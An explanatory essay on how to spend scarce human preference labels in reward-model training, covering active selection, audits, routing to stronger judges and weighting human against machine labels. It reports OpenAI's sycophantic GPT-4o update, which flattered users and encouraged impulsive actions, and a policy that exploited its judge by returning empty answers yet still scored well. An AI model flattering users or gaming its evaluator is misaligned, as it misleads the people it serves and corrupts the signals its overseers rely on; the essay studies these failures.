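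The weak labels saturated long before the correct ones. Once Llama had learned most of what it could from the weak labels, a dollar spent on correct labels brought a larger gain, and accuracy rose another five points between the two largest budgets. Training on the correct labels last, with a separate loss, also keeps the weak labels from diluting them. If a developer pooled both kinds in one training set, the correct labels might appear to saturate much earlier.

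The budgets leave out the cost of training the small model that produced the weak labels. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 correct labels, which at $1 each would have cost more than any budget in the table. The comparison therefore suits a developer who already has a cheap labeller. Mallen and Belrose also used a smaller price ratio than the hundredfold gap Lambert estimates between human and AI labels, although varying the price of weak labels changed the three regimes little. Better weak labels made the mixed regime less pronounced, because weak labels alone then did well.

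Mallen and Belrose found that larger models needed fewer correct labels on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, when the weak labels were 70% accurate. Even 1,024 correct examples did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's training procedure and earlier tuning of the model could explain some of the difference.

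A likely reason is that the models had already learned the answers in pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text, and the labels mainly showed them which question to answer. Adding two worked examples to each prompt had a similar effect, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at the $65 budget. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about preferences. Exam questions have correct answers that a large model may have already learned, but a model can't have learned in advance how a particular group of people would weigh honesty against kindness. If it has learned a different preference, a handful of labels may not replace it.

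### Why lopsided comparisons reveal little

When nearly everyone prefers the same answer, another vote provides little information about how much better that answer is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one vote gives about the true margin m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is also the curvature of the loss. To estimate the margin with a standard error of 0.5, a developer needs about 4 / [σ(m)(1 − σ(m))] votes.

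| True margin | Share of people who prefer the better answer | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 226 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 1,622 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 11,932 |

For large margins, the number grows as e^m, because the developer has to wait for a few people to vote the other way. Here m is the margin in people's preferences, not the model's. A vote that contradicts a confident model still has a large gradient.

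The exact size of a large margin usually doesn't matter, but it does when two good answers have each been compared only with the same poor answer. Suppose the good answers score 4 and 6 points above the poor one. They win 98.2% and 99.75% of their comparisons, and it takes about 670 votes to separate those rates by two standard errors. If people compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so a handful of votes will usually identify it.

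Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show how this problem affects guarantees for online RLHF, in which a judge labels new answers throughout training. R_max is the largest possible difference between two rewards. All the earlier guarantees they review require a number of labels that grows exponentially with R_max. The proofs first bound the error in predicted preferences and then convert it into an error in rewards:

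reward error ≈ preference error / [σ(m)(1 − σ(m))]

When the margin is large, the denominator is tiny and the bound becomes enormous. Chen and colleagues argue that this reflects a weakness both in the proofs and in methods that keep comparing the policy with a poor opponent. The policy's answers win almost every comparison, so the labels barely distinguish a good answer from a better one.

Their method, SE-POPO, trains the policy in stages, each against a fixed opponent. The current policy writes one answer, the opponent writes the other, and a judge picks the winner. Training fits these labels and adds a bonus for policies that might win often against the opponent, which encourages the policy to try uncertain answers. Earlier methods based the bonus on possible reward instead. The resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. As long as a much better answer exists, each stage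 improves on the old opponent by at least a constant amount of reward, so about R_max stages are enough.

The number of labels in their guarantee grows as R_max⁷/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. A seventh power eventually grows more slowly than an exponential, but if the constants in the two bounds were equal, R_max⁷ would be smaller than e^(R_max) only for a reward range above about 21, where the better answer wins all but about one comparison in two billion. At a range of 10, R_max⁷ would be 450 times larger. The guarantee answers an open theoretical question but is less useful as a guide to how many labels to buy.

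The practical evidence is modest. Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B and used a reward model as the judge, with no human labels. After three rounds, a simplified version of SE-POPO won 40.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjustment for length, compared with 38.2% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 36.1% for ordinary repeated DPO. On new prompts from the training distribution, with the same judge as in training, the three methods were within one percentage point of each other.

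A smaller experiment tested the opponent's effect directly. When the latest policy wrote both answers, its win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% in the second round to 91.2% in the third. When the initial model kept writing one of the answers, the win rate rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%. The paper's average rewards for the third round show the opposite pattern, but they contradict its text and main results, so the two figures were probably swapped. The difference in win rates is small, but it fits the theory that labels can appear to saturate because the opponent has become too easy to beat.

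### Preferences that come from the base model

Reward models usually start as language models, and some of their preferences predate any training on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured such preferences with questions that invite a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each question, they had the reward model score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and ranked the tokens by score.

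They then checked the ranking for two lists of words that psychologists had compiled, one for agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and one for communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Across 54 versions of the question and ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma model ranked "Love" highest and the Llama model ranked "Freedom" highest.

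Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any reward training. It appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they compared, and it generally grew with model size. Larger models may need fewer labels to learn a task, but this trend suggests they can also start with stronger preferences.

To see whether preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma with identical settings. In one experiment, both models made two passes over about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset. The gap between them narrowed at first, but levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. At 16 pairs per step, the models had seen about 51,000 pairs by then, so the plateau began while they were still seeing new labels.

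Another experiment used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. More data left a smaller gap at the end of training, and largely removing the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the data mattered little. However, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences. Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments would be needed to separate the two explanations.

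A developer could miss this kind of saturation completely, because reward models can score similarly on a benchmark while differing in how highly they rate "freedom" and "love". One-word answers are an artificial test, though Christian and colleagues point to earlier work in which longer answers showed the same pattern. Neither preference is a mistake in itself, but if two models trained on the same labels end up with different values, the labels have not determined those values.

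It is less clear whether the labels could have determined the inherited preferences. The datasets are general collections, and probably few of their pairs set agency against communion. In that case, most of the gradients would be nearly perpendicular to the direction that needs to change, and 100,000 pairs might contain only a few hundred relevant ones. Adding a few hundred human labels on pairs that do set the two against each other would test this. If the gap closed, the plateau came from the choice of pairs. If the gap remained, the base model would be the more likely cause. Christian and colleagues did something similar to check one of their measures. They fine-tuned Gemma to favour ten words associated with authority, and the measure detected the change. Although this was a language model trained directly on the words, the result suggests that inherited preferences can change when the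 training data addresses them.

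## Which answers should people be asked to judge?

A developer who can afford a few thousand human labels usually has far more unlabelled pairs of answers, and has to decide which ones to send to people. The simplest policy is to pick at random. Researchers in active learning, the field that studies how to choose training examples, have proposed many alternatives, most of which send people the pairs the model is unsure about.

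### Uncertainty and disagreement

Let p be the reward model's probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted vote,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

or the simpler p(1 − p), which ranks pairs in the same order. Both are largest at p = 0.5 and fall to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

The gradient gives a reason to use this measure, since a vote's weight in training is the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. If people pick A with probability q, the expected weight of one vote is

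q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

When the model's probability is right, q equals p and the expression becomes 2p(1 − p). The most uncertain pairs then also have the largest expected updates.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 abstract items with hidden values and tried to recover the values from noisy comparisons. Their best method was a tournament that favoured pairs with a high p(1 − p) in each round, where p is the estimated probability that one item beats the other. These are the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict. The tournament used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it. The simulation included no people and no language model. Its task was also easier than that of a reward model, which has to score answers that nobody has compared.

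A probability near 0.5 can mean that the model hasn't learned what people think, or that it has correctly learned that they are split. More labels help only if the model still has something to learn. To tell the two apart, a developer can train several versions of the reward model, or several small output networks ("heads") on top of one model. If head k gives probability p_k and the average over heads is p̄, then

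p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of p_k

Suppose every head predicts a 0.5 probability that people prefer the first answer in a pair. The total uncertainty is 0.25, and none of it is variance between heads, since they all predict the same even split. If half the heads predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is variance. Statisticians call the variance epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and the rest aleatoric uncertainty, which more data can't reduce. Selection by disagreement ranks pairs by the variance alone.

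People may also split evenly because they overlook a difference that matters, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a vote as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that a careful judge would see, β is the attention the labeller gives it, and η is the effect of a habit such as favouring the first answer. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²). If Δ is 2, η is zero and β is 1, the better answer wins 88% of votes, and about three votes are enough to show that it's better. If β is 0.1, it wins 55%, and the developer needs about 400. Xing argues that giving labellers more time or better tools can make up for missing attention, but choosing pairs cleverly can't.

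### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest claim for choosing pairs by disagreement comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one pair of answers compared per prompt. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. A reward model with 100 extra heads computes 100 probabilities for every pair, and the labeller judges the pair whose probabilities have the largest variance.

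Each head combines two small networks, one with random weights that never change and one that learns from the choices. Training makes the heads agree on answers like those already compared, while the fixed networks keep them disagreeing on unfamiliar answers. The heads add well under 5% to the size of the model.

In one example, the task is to say whether a remark about the water in lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Asking a person to judge the second pair would be a waste because both answers mean the same thing.

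Some of the same researchers had already found that exploration reduces the number of queries. In *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used double Thompson sampling, which picks answers that score highest under randomly drawn versions of the reward model. They updated only the reward model and left the policy fixed, whereas the newer work updates both and compares four algorithms.

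| Algorithm | Source of the answers | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Random | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy | Random | Retraining after every 25,600 choices |
| Online RLHF | Latest policy | Two of sixteen at random | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | Latest policy | The two of sixteen with the most disagreement | After every 64 choices |

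The last two rows differ almost only in how they choose pairs, so comparing them isolates the gain from selection. Comparing offline with online RLHF measures the gain from fresh answers and frequent updates. With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This tenfold gain combines the effects of online learning and uncertainty-guided selection. Asghari and colleagues conclude that each brings enormous gains, but they don't give a separate multiple for either. The comparison with periodic RLHF is uninformative at 20,000 choices because that algorithm has not yet retrained, while the online ones have made about 312 updates.

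The online gain also depends on a fix to the policy's training. Earlier online methods improve for a while and then collapse. In the new method, the learning signal for an answer is the reward model's probability that the answer beats the one it is paired with, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse.

The experiment used a reward model in place of human labellers. The model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. It scored both answers, converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and used that probability to pick one at random. Asghari and colleagues used a much larger model than Gemma so that the choices would be hard to predict, as human choices are. But unlike a person, the simulated labeller isn't affected by fatigue and doesn't overlook errors it can detect, and its preferences are never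 circular. The same model also determined the final win rates, so exploiting its mistakes would have raised a policy's win rate.

The paper's best-known number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each algorithm's win rate after n choices with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where a is the number of choices at which the win rate is 50% and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. They then extended the curves until a million choices with exploration matched a billion offline. The offline curve therefore reaches 5,000 times beyond the largest number of choices in the experiment.

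Setting two such curves equal shows that the gain grows as n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ is the value for exploration and b₂ is the value for offline RLHF. A gain of 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that b₁ is about 2.2 times b₂. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million choices would be about 70. The tenfold gain was measured with a simulated labeller, but the thousandfold gain is a projection and shouldn't be used to set a budget.

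Updating after every 64 choices also requires labels to arrive continuously. A contract with weekly deliveries over six weeks, like the one in Lambert's example, allows about six updates.

### Finding the labels that an AI got wrong

When an AI model has already labelled every pair, the developer's problem is to find its mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for them in the reward model's margins. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.)

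GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the method then computes the margin, which is the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o chose minus its score for the other answer, and sorts the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest. The sorted curve has two bends, called the "elbow" and the "knee". Before the elbow, margins are large, which means the labels fit a pattern the model has found across the dataset. After the knee, margins are small or negative even though the model trained on these labels. A label there either conflicts with the general pattern or belongs to a pair without clear features.

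The method flips the labels with the most negative margins without human review. If the margin at the elbow is 3, for example, it flips every label whose margin is below −3. People start labelling at that point, where mistakes are still common. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times by default, and on AI labels with larger margins. Pairs near the knee stay out of the training set. The cycle then repeats with new margins.

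To reduce the number of labels needed, the researchers ran this procedure on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, they collected labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. The final reward model relabelled the full dataset. The table gives accuracy on test pairs.

| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 161,000 | 93,000 |
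| Human labels | 6%, about 9,700 | 7%, about 6,500 |
| GPT-4o's labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| With targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| After relabelling the full dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |

On Anthropic's data, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs, which implies that random corrections added only about one point. Policies trained on the relabelled data also had slightly higher win rates than policies trained on the full set of human labels (58.1% versus 55.7% on Anthropic's data, and 62.3% versus 60.2% on summaries). These results are the basis for the claim that RLTHF matches full human annotation with 6–7% of the effort.

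However, some of the "human" labels in these comparisons had been changed using a reward model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it contradicted, which was 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of the summaries. They then used the revised labels both as the simulated annotator's judgments and as the correct answers. The researchers argue that the original labels contain many errors, and policies trained on the revised labels did win more often (55.7% against 51.0% on Anthropic's data). But the procedure also removes much of the disagreement that makes real corrections noisy, and it leaves labels that a similar reward model can learn easily. A developer who starts without human labels can't train a model to revise them, so real annotators would probably have to label more than 6–7% of the pairs.

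In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the method and started from labels by GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. The full method raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without any human labels, and 75.8% when human labels were included but not repeated and doubtful AI labels were kept. Choosing the right pairs achieved almost nothing when the corrections were mixed with the full set of machine labels at equal weight.

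Collecting labels in several rounds instead of all at once also improved results, by up to 4.2 points. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, so RLTHF needs far less frequent updates than the DeepMind method.

### Sending pairs to people or to another model

Some systems use a fast judge for most pairs and send the difficult ones to a better judge, which is called routing. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) route pairs from a reward model to a language model that reasons before it answers. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time but would be too slow to use on every pair.

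They measure how far a pair lies from the training data. If φ is a vector that describes the pair, the uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀCφ), with C⁻¹ = τI + the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ over the training pairs

where λ and τ are constants and I is the identity matrix. Pairs with u above a threshold go to the stronger judge. For the same number of calls, this gave better accuracy and better policies than routing at random. The measure deliberately ignores pairs on which the model is undecided but has plenty of data, since a better judge may not settle them either.

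C⁻¹ has the same form as the curvature that causes dilution, so self-generated labels create the same false certainty here as in the Kalman filter example. With a single feature, φ = 1, τ = 1 and every prediction equal to 0.8, adding 9,900 self-labels to 100 human labels reduces φᵀCφ from 1/17 to 1/1,601. Heads trained on self-labels would converge for the same reason. A developer should therefore compute uncertainty from the human-labelled pairs alone.

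Xu, Lu and colleagues sent pairs to another AI model, so their experiment doesn't show which pairs need people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides some evidence by comparing fresh labels with trusted human ones. On pairs with an uncontroversial answer, labels from AI alone agreed with the trusted labels 75% of the time, and labels from people without AI tools agreed 81% of the time. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63% and 76%. People's advantage was about twice as large on subjective pairs, which suggests sending those to people first when human labels are scarce.

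### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, found no consistent advantage for active selection in policies of up to 7 billion parameters trained with online DPO. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness prompts, random selection gave all three policies a higher win rate against the starting model, by 3 to 19 points. With a strong reward model as the judge, the two methods were within about four points of each other.

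Oh and colleagues used an unusual selection rule, though. It first keeps the prompts on which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO reward. The model already strongly favors one answer in these pairs, so it learns a lot from a label only if the judge prefers the other. The null result is strong evidence against this rule, but the experiment didn't test selection by disagreement between heads. They acknowledge that they tried only one rule. They think random selection does well because answers from the current policy are already varied and relevant, and because modern models need little steering.

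Active selection did make training more stable in the weakest setting. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs with either of two older reward models as the judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. In one collapsed run, the policy ended up returning only empty answers, yet its win rate stayed above 70%. This was a failure of the judge, and choosing different pairs would not have fixed it.

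Oh and colleagues also object that selection made each training cycle take 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time matters when a cheap AI model supplies the labels, but three minutes of computing per cycle costs little compared with human labels.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points to the margin as the weak part of many schemes. The study let an AI judge choose the best of several answers and referred a quarter of the prompts to a more reliable evaluator. Referring prompts with small margins captured 5% of the possible gain. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval on its scores, and referring the prompts with wide intervals, captured 26%. Scoring the same answers repeatedly worked about as well. A small margin may only mean that the answers are equally good, in which case it hardly matters which one wins. (RLTHF can use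 margins because it compares them with a label that already exists.)

*ActiveDPO* (2025) measures uncertainty using the language model's gradients, so the measure reflects how a label would change that particular model. The paper reports efficient learning across several models and datasets.

Few of these experiments used new human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) did, for a classifier of hate speech on TikTok. With human labels, entropy selection scored 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than random selection on four language models. But 25,000 labels from a GPT model cost $29, less than the $44 for the 530 selected human labels, and gave scores 5 to 7 points higher on three of the four models. Hate speech has a written definition that an AI labeller can follow, so this result may not carry over to preferences that nobody has written down.

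Another approach adds a bonus to the reward model's loss, intended to make the policy write more unfamiliar answers. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a common form of this bonus has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. Under some related penalties, it favours answers that the starting model already gives often.

### Confident mistakes and random audits

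The main objection to selection by uncertainty is that it misses confident mistakes. Suppose the reward model gives A a 0.98 probability of being preferred to B, but 90% of people prefer B. The pair's p(1 − p) is 0.02, so it ranks near the bottom. Yet the expected weight of a human vote on it is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88, compared with 0.50 for a pair at p = 0.5. The rule skips the label that would change the model most because it uses the model's own probability to predict how people will vote.

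Disagreement between heads doesn't fully solve this. DeepMind's 100 heads all read one network's internal representation and learn from the same choices, so they can share a preference the network acquired in pretraining.

AI labellers can share mistakes too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of answers in which one answer used markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred the markdown answer 57% of the time. Four of the five judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than that. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is large, and comparing these four judges with one another would not have revealed it.

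RLTHF would handle such a bias badly. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn to favour markdown, so the biased labels would get large margins and stay in the training set. If the judge correctly preferred a plain answer in a few pairs, those labels would conflict with the pattern and could fall beyond the knee, perhaps far enough for RLTHF to flip them automatically.

The standard reply is to send people some pairs at random, whatever the model's confidence. If a fraction f of all labels contain a certain error, n random audits include at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the developer needs

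n = log(0.05) / log(1 − f), or roughly 3/f

This assumes that an auditor always recognises the error, but real labellers often disagree with a correct label. An 84 to 16 split on every pair would produce the agreement rate in InstructGPT. With that split, a single vote contradicts 16% of correct labels and 84% of wrong ones. If a fraction f of the labels is wrong, the share of contradicted labels is 0.16 + 0.68f. The developer needs about 1.16/f² votes to separate that share from 0.16 by two standard errors, even if they know the 16% exactly.

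| Frequency of the error | Audits for a 95% chance of one example | Single votes to separate it from ordinary disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 116 |
| 5% | 59 | 465 |
| 1% | 299 | About 11,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 1.2 million |

The developer can use far fewer votes by repeating them only on the suspicious pairs. Suppose the developer asks four more people about every label that the first auditor contradicts, and counts an error only if all five contradict it. A wrong label is counted as an error with probability 0.84⁵, or 42%, and a correct one with probability 0.16⁵, or about one in 10,000. If an error occurs in 1% of pairs, auditing 715 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding a confirmed example. That takes about 1,200 votes, including the repeats, which is a tenth of the number in the table.

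Audits of this size fit into a normal budget. A developer who buys 20,000 labels and reserves 10% for random pairs can audit 2,000, enough for a 95% chance of including an error that affects 0.15% of pairs, though confirming the error would take extra votes. RLTHF includes a small audit in which people check less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the pairs with large margins. In Anthropic's data that is at most 161 pairs. A sample of 161 would have an 80% chance of including a mistake that affects 1% of the large-margin pairs, but only a 15% chance of including one that affects 0.1%.

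Dividing the audit by topic helps when errors cluster. If the model is wrong on half of its medical pairs, and medical pairs make up 2% of the data, these errors make up 1% of the data. A random audit would need 299 pairs for a 95% chance of including one of them, while five random medical pairs would give at least the same chance. But the developer has to suspect the right topic, so some of the audited pairs should still be drawn from the whole pool.

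Audits can be uneven without losing their value, provided that every pair keeps some chance of selection. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use this to estimate the average human label over a whole dataset. In the ideal form of their method, each pair contributes

m + (R/π)(Y − m)

where m is a prediction of the human label from AI judgements, π is the probability of an audit, R is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise, and Y is the human label. If a pair had a 5% chance of an audit and a person contradicts the prediction, the correction counts twenty times, on behalf of similar pairs that nobody checked. The average is therefore right even if the AI judgements are biased. With π at zero for confident pairs, no weighting could recover the mistakes among them.

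Audits are most efficient when the probability of asking a person to judge a pair is proportional to the spread of human labels on that kind of pair, with a fixed minimum. Gao, Hu and colleagues estimate the spread from earlier audits, so an AI judge's confidence alone doesn't lower its audit rate. On votes from Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) similarly recommends collecting AI ratings for everything and asking more people where those ratings predict human ratings poorly. Both designs estimate averages, so they can show that a labeller is biased but can't identify each wrong label.

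Random audits are a poor way to collect corrections once the developer knows what the mistake is. If an error occurs in 1% of pairs, a random audit of 299 pairs will contain about three examples, and collecting 100 would take an audit of about 10,000. But if someone notices from those three that the model rewards, say, confident medical advice without a source, the developer can search the pool for similar pairs and have people judge them, even those the model scores with high confidence.

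## How should scarce human labels be combined with many machine labels?

The simplest way to combine a few hundred human labels on suspicious pairs with thousands of machine labels is to pool them in one training set. Pooling needs no extra settings, and it worked for He and colleagues because their model's labels mostly agreed with the human ones. When the two kinds of label conflict, the far more numerous machine labels dilute the effect of the human ones.

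### How much should one human label count?

The right weight depends on how wrong the machine labels are. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of people who prefer style A. Human votes are right on average, but each has a variance v, which is at most 0.25. Machine labels are equally noisy, and their average is also off by an amount b. If each of N machine labels has a weight of 1, the expected squared error is smallest when each human label has a weight of

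w = 1 + b²N/v

The formula includes the number of machine labels but not the number of human labels, so a developer who doubles the machine labels should nearly double the weight of each human label. The table uses 100 human labels, 9,900 machine labels and v = 0.25. Its last two columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate in percentage points. The human labels alone would give an error of 5.0 points.

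| Error in the machine average | Best weight per human label | Human share of total weight | Typical error if pooled | Typical error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 point | 5 | 5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 points | 100 | 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 points | 1,585 | 94% | 19.8 | 4.9 |

Pooling is fine when the machine labels are nearly unbiased. If they are off by 20 points, they reduce the error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points, even with the best weighting. The developer doesn't know the bias b and has to estimate it from the same 100 human labels, which can't reliably distinguish a bias of 5 points from none. In a real reward model, b also varies by topic, so any single weight will be too high for some pairs and too low for others.

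Large weights let a few human labels determine the fit. Survey statisticians measure this with an effective sample size, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. At a weight of 100 per human label, the 10,000 labels have an effective size of 392, and at a weight of 1,585 it is 113. Large weights also increase the effect of individual mistakes. If people split 84 to 16 on every pair, about 16 of the 100 human labels favor the less popular answer, and at a weight of 100 each of those counts as much as 100 machine labels.

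A neural network can also reduce the loss on heavily weighted human labels by memorising the labelled pairs. Repeating labels, as RLTHF does, has much the same effect as weighting them and adds no information. A sensible precaution is to raise the weight in steps and stop when the loss on held-out human labels stops falling.

*PerSPL*, the method for personal reward models, can give human labels large weights because it fits only two to five numbers for a new user, which leaves little room to memorise. Human-labelled pairs make up 60–80% of its main loss after the first round. In one setting, each user has 50 labelled pairs and up to 1,000 machine-labelled answers, so one human comparison counts up to about 47 times as much as one machine-labelled answer. Accuracy stayed stable across the weights the researchers tested.

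### When an added signal weakens the main one

A signal can also lose influence when a developer adds another one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, days after its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains the policy on several reward signals, and that their relative weights shape the policy's behaviour. The update examined in the post added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

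Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while clicks score the flattering answer three points higher. If we add clicks to the primary signal with a weight of 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. Raising the weight to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy specifically.

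The case is only a partial analogy for human corrections. Thumbs-up clicks come from people, so this was not a failure in which machine labels outweighed human ones. OpenAI also combined the signals in the policy's reward, not in a reward model's training loss. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Because OpenAI doesn't report how it weighted the signals or compare the model with one trained without the clicks, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the failure came from the clicks. The case is still good evidence that a plausible combination of signals can fail in a real product.

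### Training on human labels last

A developer can train on machine labels first and human labels last, as Mallen and Belrose did with their weak and correct labels, instead of combining both in one loss. In the one-parameter example, the model would start the last stage with a 0.80 probability for style A and then train only on the 100 votes for B. With a step size of 0.1 on the average loss, the probability would fall to 0.50 after about 21 steps and to 0.20 after about 44 more. Training on the pooled loss would converge to 0.792.

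The drawback is that the last stage leaves out the machine labels on other topics, which in the pooled loss protect what the model has already learned there. If the human labels all concern medical advice, training on them may also change how the model scores poems. The number of training steps now controls how much the human labels influence the model, as the weight did in the pooled loss. The developer again needs held-out human labels to choose that number, including some from topics that the training corrections don't cover.

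The order also depends on where the machine labels come from. Another AI model can label every pair before people label any, so the human labels can come last. Self-generated labels need at least a seed set of human labels first, as in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*. A developer who expects later corrections could start with a seed set and finish with a short training stage on the corrections.

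### Using human labels to calibrate or filter

A developer can also keep human labels out of the loss and use them only to measure how reliable the machine labels are. Suppose people check 100 labels on which an AI judge was more than 90% confident, and they agree with 70. The developer can then drop all labels in that confidence range or give them a soft target of 0.70, which lowers the target margin from at least 2.2 to 0.85. With 100 checks, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 61% to 79%. Estimating the rate with similar precision in each of ten confidence ranges would take about 1,000 human labels.

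If 30 of every 100 labels are wrong, calibration can adjust confidence on average but can't identify the wrong labels. It justifies reversing labels only in a group where people disagree with the judge more than half the time. For example, if people accept only 30% of the judge's labels on medical pairs, the developer can flip those labels, but must check medical pairs separately to find this out.

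*PerSPL* calibrates the scores of individual answers. For each user, it marks the preferred answers in that user's labelled pairs 1 and the rejected ones 0, then fits a non-decreasing curve that converts an answer's reward score into an estimated probability that the user would prefer it. Unlabelled answers with a probability above a threshold, between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the dataset, become positive examples. Those with a probability below one minus the threshold become negative examples, and the method skips the rest. *PerSPL* refits the curve after every pass over the training data, using only the human-labelled pairs, so the machine labels can affect the curve only by changing the reward model's scores.

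Labelling single answers, unlike labelling pairs, requires scores that are comparable across prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss fixes only margins, so the answers to one prompt may score 101 and 100 while the answers to another score 1 and 0, and no single threshold can sort both sets. *PerSPL* therefore penalises the squared average score of each labelled pair, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit summaries, adding machine-labelled answers lowered accuracy for the users in the training set by 2.9 to 6.5 points without this penalty, and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it.

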